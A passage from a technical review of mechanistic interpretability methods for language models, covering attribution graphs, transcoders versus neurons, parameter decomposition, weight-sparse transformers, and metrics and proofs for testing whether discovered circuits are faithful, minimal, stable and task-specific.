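The interventions give mixed results. Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the effects on later features and the graphs' predictions. They also made the same changes to the local replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the two models' responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

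Some of the agreement also comes from how the experiments were set up. The researchers kept the attention patterns fixed during interventions, so a feature's direct effect on the next feature was almost certain to match the graph. Only the effects further along were a substantial test of the graph. The researchers also usually chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect, and often had to push features to negative values to change the output.

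Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from these successes, and even these examples explain only a small part of what the model does.

Many failures involve attention. Claude completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph connects this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to it. Induction heads explained that step in Elhage and colleagues' two-layer model. Ameisen and colleagues admit that their method is arguably a step backward in this respect.

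The graphs also leave out inactive features, even though a model's answer may depend on one feature suppressing another. When Claude refused a disguised request for malware, almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace why it refused.

### Later versions of the method

Anthropic released tools for drawing attribution graphs of open-weight models in May 2025. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath later described replications and extensions by researchers at Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) chooses the transcoder's active features by pooling the candidates from all layers and keeping the strongest, so some layers can use more features than others instead of all using the same number.

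In 2025, Kamath and colleagues extended the graphs to attention patterns by scoring pairs of features, one on the query side and one on the key side. Gao and colleagues call this progress but say it doesn't usually produce simple circuits, because the computation is spread over many heads.

### The case for going back to neurons

Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders clearly outperformed neurons, but two papers from 2026 suggest that the comparison was biased against neurons. The baseline in the original comparison kept the neurons with the largest activations, and a large activation doesn't necessarily have much effect on the output.

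Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, chose neurons by their estimated effect instead. They studied subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, using sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars have". Much of the earlier work had treated the MLP layer's output dimensions as neurons, but a matrix has already mixed the real neurons together to produce those dimensions. Using the real neurons made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Switching from integrated gradients to relevance patching closed the remaining gap with SAE features.

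With about 200 neurons, the circuit kept nearly all of the logit difference when the researchers ablated the other neurons, and ablating the circuit itself removed nearly all of it. But these circuits contain only MLP neurons, so neither test ablated the attention heads. Wang and colleagues' test of the IOI circuit left the MLP layers running instead.

Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas example in a version of Llama. They found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. Those 23 formed six groups matching the ones in Claude. Changing the activation of one "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital on most of the 50 questions. This makes individual neurons look more useful than their reputation, but Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret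 easily.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, reproduced the poor result for neurons, then improved it by keeping only the most active neurons in each MLP layer and passing the layer's output through one extra trained matrix. The resulting predictions were closer to the original model's than those made with transcoders, even though the reconstruction error remained much higher. Some of what transcoders learn therefore seems to improve reconstruction without affecting the model's predictions.

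They also examined 13 open-source transcoders and found that many features were nearly copies of single neurons. In later layers, these copies accounted for over half of all feature activations. The remaining features were much less stable. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a million-feature transcoder twice from different random starts, only about 22,000 features recurred, and nearly half of those were copies of neurons.

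Accuracy also seems to depend heavily on the copies. In Llama 3.1 8B, ablating the features that matched 28 known arithmetic neurons cut addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

Transcoders still did better than neurons on specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases. The best-matching transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase 75.6% of the time, while neurons almost never did. On a prompt about translating the Russian word for "red", Gemma 3 4B used three polysemantic neurons, and the transcoder combined neurons into cleaner features for the colour. One family of transcoders also scored better than neurons when the researchers built attribution graphs from each.

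Most of this evidence concerns ordinary transcoders. In two cross-layer transcoders, the features that relied most on their connections to later layers resembled neurons least. This made Shabalin and Piotrowski suspect that those connections don't reflect the original model, though they describe the result as preliminary. For now, neurons look like the baseline that any learned unit should beat, at least in later layers.

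### Splitting up the weights

SAEs and transcoders learn to imitate a model's activations, so they may get similar results in a different way. Parameter decomposition instead divides up the model's own weights. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, build on two versions of the idea from 2025. They write each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices, called subcomponents:

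W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each subcomponent reads from one direction, v, and writes to another, u. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which lets the method separate computations in superposition. An extra term holds the difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents.

Training optimizes the subcomponents so that only a few are necessary on any one input and the model keeps working when the others are partly or fully ablated, in any combination. The second condition matters because two subcomponents might contribute +5 and −5. Removing both would change nothing, so they would look unnecessary, but removing just one would change the result. The later of the two 2025 versions tested random combinations, while Bushnaq and colleagues search for the combinations that do the most damage.

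They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The method gave a better trade-off than transcoders between the number of active units and accuracy, and split concepts into overly specific units less often. It also works on attention layers, where the subcomponents typically span several heads. For example, one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent together detect "it" followed by a verb such as "is". A circuit made of whole heads would not show this division. The researchers also used the subcomponents to manually edit the model's predictions about emotions. However, the model is much smaller than those that researchers have studied with transcoders.

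### Training models to be easier to take apart

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained transformers that are easier to decompose. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron connects to very few others and has less opportunity to mix concepts.

They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks. For each task, they used mask learning with mean ablation to find a small circuit that kept the prediction error below a target. Each node was a very small unit, such as a single neuron or a single dimension of a head, and each edge was one nonzero weight. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model that predicted code equally well.

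One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.
2. In layer 10, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, which determines the closing mark.

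Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the text so far. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The model made this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a new failure is better evidence of understanding the circuit than preserving the original behaviour.

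*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial share of the nonzero weights in these transformers have an understandable role on their own, a far larger share than in a dense 70-million-parameter Pythia model.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. For a fixed total size, making a model sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Making it wider with the same number of nonzero weights gives smaller circuits and better predictions. However, Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones.

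To study existing models, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. Changing the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark made the dense model much more likely to output the other type. A second test had a weaker effect. Both tests used a four-layer dense model, so it is unclear whether the approach would work on a large one.

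### Why circuits in different units are hard to compare

| Unit | Reconstruction error | Training before the search |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | None | None |
| MLP neurons | None | None |
| Cross-layer transcoder features | About 11.5% for the 18-layer model, 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku | One transcoder per model |
| Weight subcomponents | A remainder, kept as an extra term | One decomposition per model |
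| Nodes of a weight-sparse model | None for the sparse model | A whole new model |

Counting nodes makes circuits built from large units look small. One MLP layer of Llama 3.1 8B counts as a single node but contains 14,336 neurons, about 70 times as many as the whole subject-verb circuit. Researchers also count nodes differently. Arora and colleagues treat the same neuron at two token positions as two nodes, while Gao and colleagues keep or remove a node at every position at once. The field's shared benchmark uses a weighted edge count to allow for some differences in unit size.

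Reconstruction error complicates tests of faithfulness. If researchers leave the error nodes running, the circuit's score includes the effect of computation that nobody has explained. If they ablate the nodes, even a circuit with every relevant feature may fail. Arora and colleagues let the SAE circuits include error terms with a large enough estimated effect, which makes it more impressive that neuron circuits performed equally well.

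Training a cross-layer transcoder takes a lot of compute, which is hard to assign to any one circuit because researchers can reuse the transcoder for any number of prompts. Using neurons requires no such training. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a transcoder would take about 210 hours on an H100, a data-centre processor, for a model with 2 billion parameters, and about 3,844 hours for one with 9 billion. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source library, trained a smaller transcoder for the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 in 17 hours on eight H100s.

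Training a larger transcoder also changes the units. Ameisen and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also became more specific as the transcoder grew. A larger transcoder may therefore reconstruct the model more accurately while dividing what looks like one step into more nodes. Two circuits for the same behaviour can then differ in size just because one team trained a larger transcoder.

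## Testing whether a circuit accounts for the behaviour

A circuit found by a search is only a hypothesis, whatever its units. The usual test is to ablate everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the behaviour remains. Researchers also ablate the circuit itself, look for missing or unnecessary parts, or check the explanation of what each part does. A circuit can pass one of these tests and fail another.

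### Faithfulness

Faithfulness compares the circuit with the full model, on a scale that starts from the model with everything ablated:

faithfulness = (circuit alone − everything ablated) / (full model − everything ablated)

Each term is usually an average logit difference. "Circuit alone" means the model with every component outside the circuit ablated. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov use this version in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) because it lets them compare tasks that use different measures.

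Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4, and ablating everything lowers it to −1. If the circuit alone gives 3.5, its faithfulness is (3.5 + 1) / (4 + 1) = 0.9. Wang and colleagues report 87% for the IOI circuit using a simpler formula, which divides the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. In this example, that formula gives 3.5 / 4 = 0.875.

If the circuit leaves out some heads that lower the right answer's logit, such as the negative name movers, it might reach a logit difference of 5 on its own, for a faithfulness of (5 + 1) / (4 + 1) = 1.2. Researchers call a score above 1 overshoot. Interactions between components can also cause it. Hanna and colleagues rank edges by the absolute value of their scores to avoid leaving out parts that work against the right answer.

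A circuit can score exactly 1 and still contain mistakes. If it leaves out one head that adds 1 to the logit difference and another that subtracts 1, the two omissions cancel and the circuit's logit difference still matches the full model's.

### Necessity

Necessity measures how much of the behaviour disappears when researchers ablate the circuit and leave the rest of the model running:

necessity = (full model − circuit ablated) / (full model − everything ablated)

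Vaidyanathan and colleagues call this measure "kill". It can disagree with faithfulness. For example, suppose the proposed circuit contains only A from the earlier pair of components, A and B. The full model has a logit difference of 4, and ablating everything reduces it to 0.

| How A and B combine | Logit difference with A alone | Logit difference with A ablated | Faithfulness | Necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
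| Either is enough | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Both are needed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the first case the circuit is faithful but unnecessary, because B can still produce the behaviour when A is removed. In the second, it is necessary but unfaithful, because A can't produce the behaviour without B.

The necessity score can also exceed 1. The IOI circuit scores about 1.29 because ablating it does more damage than ablating every head. A high score doesn't prove that the circuit is specific to the task, since ablating components that many tasks rely on would also do a lot of damage.

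### Completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed two further criteria. A circuit is complete if it includes everything that matters to the behaviour, even parts that matter only when something else fails. Chen and colleagues state this as a requirement that the circuit and the model give similar outputs under any knockout. In the first row of the table, ablating A leaves the full model at 4 and the circuit at 0, so the circuit is incomplete even though it is perfectly faithful.

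The "any knockout" condition is hard to test fully because the IOI circuit has too many subsets of heads to try them all, so Wang and colleagues tried random ones. Hanna and colleagues object that even this takes a lot of computation and that it's unclear which random ablations are sensible.

A circuit is minimal if it has no unnecessary parts, but this can mean several things. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, define four grades and illustrate them with a toy network. It has two inputs, x and y, each 0 or 1, and six components:

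- a outputs y
- b and c both output x
- d and e both output "x XOR y", which is 1 if exactly one of x and y is 1
- f always outputs 0

The network combines all six values with XOR. Pairs of identical values cancel, so the output is always y. A circuit counts as faithful here if it also outputs y on every input.

| Grade | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one component is essential | a, b, c, d, e |
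| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks the circuit | a, b, c |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks the circuit | b, d |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit is faithful | a |

A search that removes one component at a time can make the mistake in the second example. Removing b or c alone breaks the circuit, but removing both leaves a, which is enough. Hadad and colleagues prove that a greedy search reaches a locally minimal circuit if it keeps going over the remaining components until it can't remove any more. The number of tests can grow with the square of the number of components, and the result may still contain pairs that could be removed together.

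Circuit size also depends on how much faithfulness the researcher requires. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compared IOI circuits in an ordinary model and an adversarially trained one. At a faithfulness threshold of 85%, the two circuits were the same size, but close to full faithfulness, the ordinary model's circuit was much larger.

### How the procedure changes the score

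In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found that no two of seven earlier studies had used the same ablation procedure. They then used different procedures to retest the IOI circuit, which Wang and colleagues had tested using mean ablation on whole heads, treating each token position separately.

| Change to the procedure | Effect on the IOI circuit's score |
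|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole heads | Substantially higher |
| Use counterfactual values instead of averages | Lower, but not statistically significant for edges |
| Ablate without regard to the circuit's token positions | Lower |
| Calculate the averages from more prompts | Higher |
| Test only prompts that start with the repeated name | Higher than for the other order |
| Average the percentages for individual prompts | Substantially higher |

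Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as edges at particular token positions, so ablating edges at those positions is arguably the fairest test. The median score on that test was well over 100%.

The last row of the table concerns only how the scores are averaged. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2 / 2.25, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. On the real prompts, a few individual scores reached tens of thousands of percent.

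The problem also appears outside IOI. Miller and colleagues tested a circuit in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia that recalls whether an athlete plays football, basketball or baseball. When the parts outside the circuit were given values from an athlete in another sport, accuracy fell to 0%, below the 33% expected from guessing, because those parts were supplying the wrong sport. This doesn't refute the original researchers, who only wanted to find where the model recalls the fact.

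Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. Zero ablation removes the information that the IOI sentence must end with a name, so the circuit has to compute that too. Replacing activations with their averages over similar sentences preserves that information, so the circuit only has to select the right name. Both tests are reasonable, and they give different results. But this reasoning doesn't justify differences caused by the order of averaging or the number of prompts averaged, because neither has anything to do with the circuit's task.

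Later work makes the extreme scores on individual prompts look less worrying. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) found that they usually occur where the full model barely responds to the change of prompt, so the formula divides by a number close to zero. If the full model's output measure changes by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21, faithfulness is 21, although the two changes differ by only 0.2. The pattern held across three tasks in GPT-2 small and the 160-million-parameter Pythia. This explains the spread between prompts, but not the differences between ablation procedures.

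### Statistical tests

A faithfulness score is also hard to interpret without something to compare it to. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, developed three strict tests:

- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the full model should each do better about half the time. Shi and colleagues allowed the circuit to win on anywhere from 40% to 60% of prompts.
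- **Independence.** Once the circuit is gone, the rest of the model's performance should have no statistical relationship with the full model's performance on the same prompts.
- **Minimality.** Removing any edge should matter more than removing an edge from a random path added to the circuit for comparison.

The tests covered six circuits. Two come from tiny transformers compiled from a known program, and these behaved as an ideal circuit should. Researchers found the other four in trained models. One of these, the docstring circuit, is in a four-layer attention-only model and completes parameter names in Python function documentation.

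| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The two circuits that passed any test are small and come from toy models, while the two that failed every test come from GPT-2 small. However, the equivalence test counts only how often the circuit or the full model does better, not by how much, so it can pass a circuit with large errors in both directions and fail one that is very slightly worse on every prompt. Passing also means only that the test found no evidence against the circuit, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often a bad circuit would pass.

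The IOI and Greater-Than circuits did better on easier tests. Both were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, so they are far from arbitrary. But both contain many unnecessary edges, since Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges and about half of the Greater-Than circuit's with little effect on faithfulness.

They also noticed that ablating either of these circuits did more damage than ablating the whole model, and thought the measure might reflect quirks of the dataset. Vaidyanathan and colleagues' later work on IOI suggests another explanation, which is that the remaining heads push the model towards the wrong name once the circuit is ablated.

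### Overlap with a known circuit

When researchers already have a circuit for a task, they often judge a new one by how many components the two share. Hanna and colleagues argue that this is a poor substitute for testing faithfulness, because some components matter far more than others. For example, the edge from the input to the first MLP layer is often crucial. A circuit missing only that edge would overlap almost perfectly with the known circuit but might not work at all.

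Researchers have tested circuits by running them on each other's tasks. One task was to complete "Tirana, the capital of" with the right country, and another was to name a category, as in "diamonds, and other" followed by "gems". The two circuits had a node overlap of 0.58 (the number of shared nodes divided by the number in either circuit). The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit had only 0.2 on the category task, so a single overlap figure can't predict both results.

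Across all pairs of tasks, the correlation between circuit overlap and faithfulness was above 0.8, mainly because circuits with almost nothing in common don't work on each other's tasks. Overlap is a much weaker guide to faithfulness when it is moderate, which is where researchers most need a test.

### Variation between samples and settings

The same method may also return a different circuit each time. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this variation for edge attribution patching and its variants. They calculated the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small and found that an edge's effect typically varied between prompts by about half its average. When they estimated the effects with attribution patching instead, the variation often exceeded the average.

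They then resampled the prompts 100 times, with replacement, and searched for a circuit each time. Across three tasks and three models, the edge overlap between two of these circuits averaged 0.56. Two circuits of 100 edges each would have that overlap if they shared 72. Paraphrasing the prompts changed the circuits less, with an overlap of 0.80. The circuits were less stable in the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 than in GPT-2 small.

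Changing the search settings could have a much larger effect. On the Greater-Than task in the instruction-tuned version of Llama, six of seven settings gave circuits with similar error rates, each disagreeing with the full model on about 20% of prompts. But their overlap with the most typical circuit ranged from 0.086 to 1, which supports Hanna and colleagues' point that overlap between circuits may not indicate how well they perform.

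The other two tasks are weaker evidence. The IOI circuits in that model had only 3 to 12 edges and gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of prompts. The subject-verb circuits were about as bad. Tiny circuits that don't reproduce the behaviour unsurprisingly also differ from one another, and larger, more faithful ones might be more stable.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap under resampling is at least 0.8. Better scoring may help circuits reach that threshold. EAP-IG scores an activation by multiplying its total change by the average gradient. Wu and colleagues instead multiply the gradient at each step by the change during that step. Suppose that, on the path from one prompt to the other, an activation stays at 0 for the first half, where the gradient is 1, and rises to 10 in the second half, where the gradient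 is 0. EAP-IG gives it a score of 10 × 0.5 = 5, although the rise had no effect on the output. The new method gives it 0. In models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, circuits found with the new method on different samples overlapped at least as much as those found with EAP-IG, and often more.

### Worst-case inputs

Averages can also hide inputs on which a circuit fails badly. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) tested three published circuits, each on a million combinations of an original and a counterfactual prompt. It measured the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the model's, where lower is better.

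| Circuit | Average | 99th percentile | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |

The Greater-Than circuit performed fairly well, and its top answer matched the model's even on its ten worst combinations. The IOI circuit did worst on sentences about romantic objects, such as a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso speculate that parts outside the circuit become active in those contexts. The dataset contained only eight objects, so other objects might cause more failures.

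This test was harsher than the original because its counterfactual sentences could differ in object and place as well as names, whereas Wang and colleagues changed only the names. Some of the IOI failures may therefore come from parts of the model that handle objects and places, which Wang and colleagues never claimed were in the circuit.

Sampling can show that bad cases are rare, but no number of samples can rule them out or put a limit on how bad the worst case is. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that 1,282 random samples are enough to put a limit on the 95th percentile with 95% confidence.

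Hadad and colleagues use a verifier, a program that computes guaranteed bounds on a network's output over a whole region of inputs. They run the circuit and the model side by side on the same input, and the verifier bounds the largest difference between their outputs. A second version covers every value the ablated components could take over a region of inputs. Circuits found by ordinary sampling-based searches failed under even tiny changes to the input. All of these experiments used image models.

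In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) verify sparse autoencoders and transcoders for language models, rather than circuits. They treat a word and its synonyms as a region of possible inputs and bound how far the autoencoder's or transcoder's output can be from the activations it imitates. In GPT-2, the errors grew in later layers. Retraining one sparse autoencoder with the verifier in mind cut the guaranteed error bound by about 90%, but only two or three of its 20 most active features were certain to stay in the top 20 when synonyms replaced words. This instability may come partly from the language model itself, because replacing one word with a synonym changed the model's next-token prediction 21% of the time. Current verifiers can't handle a complete language model, so Ladner and Althoff check one layer at a time.

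### Causal scrubbing

In 2022, Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced causal scrubbing, which tests whether researchers have correctly explained what a circuit's parts do. The tests described so far don't check this. The researcher states what information each part of the circuit carries, then replaces that part's activation with its activation on a random prompt that matches on that information. If a head supposedly detects whether a number is even, its activation on 4 should be interchangeable with its activation on 10. If the explanation is right, the model should perform as well after these replacements as it did before.

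Researchers used this test to find that the four-step account of induction heads was incomplete. A good result shows that the details the explanation ignores don't matter on average over the sampled prompts. They may still matter for individual prompts, and errors in opposite directions can cancel.

Causal scrubbing is often intractable in large models because it treats every path from input to output separately, so Miller and colleagues left it out of their comparison. It also requires an explanation for every part of a circuit, which is hard when there are hundreds. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' path patching drops this requirement and tests only which paths matter.

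### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction, which Geiger and colleagues applied to neural networks in 2021, compares the model with a complete algorithm. Researchers write down the algorithm and match each variable to a place in the model. They then perform an interchange intervention on both, setting a variable in the algorithm to the value it would have on a second prompt and patching the matching activations from that prompt into the model. If the model and the algorithm still give the same answer over many pairs of prompts, the algorithm is a good description of the model at that level of detail.

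Suppose the IOI algorithm has a variable for whether the repeated name is the first or second of the two names in the sentence. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", its value is "second". Changing it to "first" makes the algorithm treat Mary as the repeated name and answer "John". If the S-inhibition heads carry this variable, patching in their activations from a sentence that repeats the first of its two names should make GPT-2 small answer "John" too. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, reversing the position signal made the model favour the wrong name, which fits this prediction.

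A match on such swaps is stronger evidence than faithfulness because the model has to change its answer in the way the algorithm predicts. But it supports only the variables, locations and prompts that researchers have tested. With 1,000 prompts there are almost a million ordered pairs for each variable, and changing several variables at once adds more combinations. The larger obstacle is that researchers need an algorithm to start with, and they can write one for IOI or simple arithmetic but not for most of what a large model does.

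### Proofs of performance

A proof can replace sampling. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has one layer, one attention head and no MLP. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copies what it attends to.

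The simplest way to prove such a model's accuracy is to run it on all 16.8 million possible sequences. Knowing how the model works allows a shorter proof. For the sequence 10, 50, 20, 30, it is enough to check simpler sequences that contain the largest number (50), the last number (30) and at most one of the others. If the model gets all of those right, it must get the original right too. Where the proof skips a calculation, it assumes the worst value the skipped part could have.

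| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler sequences | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also replace parts of the model with approximations | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

The second proof takes about four million times less computation than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The guarantee covers every input and holds even if the researchers have misunderstood the model, because a bad explanation can only lower the guaranteed accuracy. Researchers can therefore also use the method to grade explanations, since a better explanation gives a higher guarantee for the same amount of computation.

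The main obstacle to scaling is that worst-case errors accumulate. Gross and colleagues could approximate the product of several matrices accurately. When they approximated each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude too large, which made the guarantee worthless. More layers would make this worse. If each layer could enlarge earlier errors by 10%, the worst case after 32 layers would be about 21 times the original error, even if the real errors mostly cancelled. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might estimate typical errors instead, which would not give a strict guarantee.

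Researchers have since applied the idea to tasks other than finding the largest number, but not to ordinary language. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes it as a general way to score the accuracy and simplicity of an explanation, and lists two follow-up studies. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), later proofs gave meaningful guarantees for transformers trained on modular addition and other group operations, and more detailed explanations again gave better bounds. The same paper says the main barrier to larger models is the difficulty of writing the proofs, which researchers had done by hand. It also suggests that auxiliary models whose features span several layers would suit such proofs better than ordinary sparse autoencoders.

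## Whether a circuit recurs across inputs and belongs to one task

A circuit can score high on necessity without explaining much about the task. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the output of GPT-2 small's first MLP layer with counterfactual values, the model could no longer do any of the tasks they tested. A circuit made of that one layer would look highly necessary for indirect object identification (IOI) but reveal almost nothing about how the model chooses a name.

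Li and Subramani propose two further checks. Consistency measures how much the circuits found for different examples of one task share the same components. Specificity measures how much more ablating a circuit harms its own task than other tasks.

### How to measure them

To measure consistency, Li and Subramani find a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts, made up of the 10% of components that score highest on that prompt. The task circuit contains every component that appears in at least a chosen share of these circuits, usually half. Reuse is the average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task circuit. With four prompts, it might look like this:

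| Prompt | Its circuit | Share that belongs to the task circuit (a, b, c) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c, d | 75% |
| 2 | a, b, c, e | 75% |
| 3 | a, b, f, g | 50% |
| 4 | a, c, h, i | 50% |

Reuse here is 62.5%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 100% would leave only *a* in the task circuit and reduce reuse to 25%.

The specificity gap compares the damage that different circuits do to the same task:

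gap = (accuracy lost by ablating the task's own circuit) − (average accuracy lost by ablating other tasks' circuits)

If ablating the addition circuit lowers addition accuracy by 60 points, and ablating two other tasks' circuits lowers it by 50 and 40 points, an average of 45, the gap is 60 − 45 = 15 points. A gap near zero means that ablating another task's circuit harms addition about as much. Overlap between circuits is again measured by the Jaccard index, the number of components the circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

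Ablating any large set of components hurts a model, so Li and Subramani also ablate a random set from outside the circuit, with the same number of components of each type. They define necessity as the extra accuracy lost by ablating the circuit instead of the random set, as a fraction of normal accuracy. If accuracy is normally 90% and falls to 72% with the random set ablated and 27% with the circuit ablated, necessity is (72 − 27)/90 = 0.5.

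### Consistent or specific, but not both

Li and Subramani tested five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families on six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage, and the easy and hard parts of ARC, a set of school science questions. They scored components with both EAP-IG and relevance patching. The table gives the median for reuse and averages for the other two measures.

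| Units and method | Reuse | Necessity | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP layers, relevance patching | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| MLP neurons, relevance patching | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLP layers are consistent across inputs but hardly specific to one task. With EAP-IG, ablating another task's circuit hurts a task about as much as ablating its own. Neuron circuits are much more specific, but about 96% of the neurons in a typical prompt's circuit appear in fewer than half of the other prompts' circuits. The few that recur more often still matter a great deal, with an average necessity of about 0.5.

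IOI is an exception, because ablating its neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. This fits Wang and colleagues' account, in which attention heads mainly perform the task. The Boolean logic circuits had low necessity with either kind of unit.

Some of the consistency arises because the model has few MLP layers to choose from. A prompt's circuit in Gemma 2 2B has about 24 components, and EAP-IG takes nearly all of them from the model's 26 MLP layers. Any two sets of 24 MLP layers must share at least 22, which gives a Jaccard index of at least about 0.85 whatever the tasks are. The random control also breaks down, because such a circuit leaves only two MLP layers for the control.

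High reuse doesn't show that a model has learned a task. Across ten training checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, reuse at a strict 95% threshold peaked within the first 32 billion tokens, when accuracy on most of the tasks was still near chance, and then fell.

The components that belong to only one task's circuit might still be specific to that task. To test this, Li and Subramani split each pair of circuits into a shared part and two exclusive parts, and ablated each separately. On every task except addition, ablating the shared part did the most damage, and ablating the exclusive part hurt other tasks about as much as its own. Addition's exclusive components accounted for 95% of accuracy on addition but 25% on the other tasks, so a circuit of heads and MLP layers can be specific to its task in at least one case.

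Circuits differed more between search methods than between tasks. EAP-IG and relevance patching found circuits for the same task with an average overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. This may be partly because the two methods estimated different effects. Li and Subramani ran relevance patching from the counterfactual prompt, which estimates restoration effects, while EAP-IG averages gradients between the two prompts. Ranking the IOI heads by removal effect gives a very different order from ranking them by restoration effect. Relevance patching also produced circuits of heads and MLP layers with a necessity of only 0.11, so some of the disagreement may come from relevance patching choosing components that ablation shows to be unimportant.

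Building circuits from sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons did not solve the problem. In Gemma 2 2B, average reuse was 17.3% for feature circuits and 9.4% for neuron circuits, but most of the difference came from the addition task. The specificity gaps were almost the same, at 28.3% of normal accuracy for feature circuits and 29.7% for neuron circuits. Feature circuits were about a tenth the size, averaging 226 features compared with 2,242 neurons. However, the autoencoders failed to capture up to 53% of the variation in the activations, and the researchers left the uncaptured part in place during the ablations.

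A circuit made of features can also recur across prompts without being necessary for the task. For IOI, 256 features recurred in at least half of the prompts, but ablating them left accuracy at 100%. Ablating each prompt's own top features instead cut the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20, making that name at least 160,000 times less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name vary from prompt to prompt.

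The main results held when mean ablation replaced zero ablation. The experiments included no model above 4 billion parameters and no task that takes several steps, and they leave open whether a larger model might have room for circuits that are both consistent and specific.

### Subtracting the damage to other tasks

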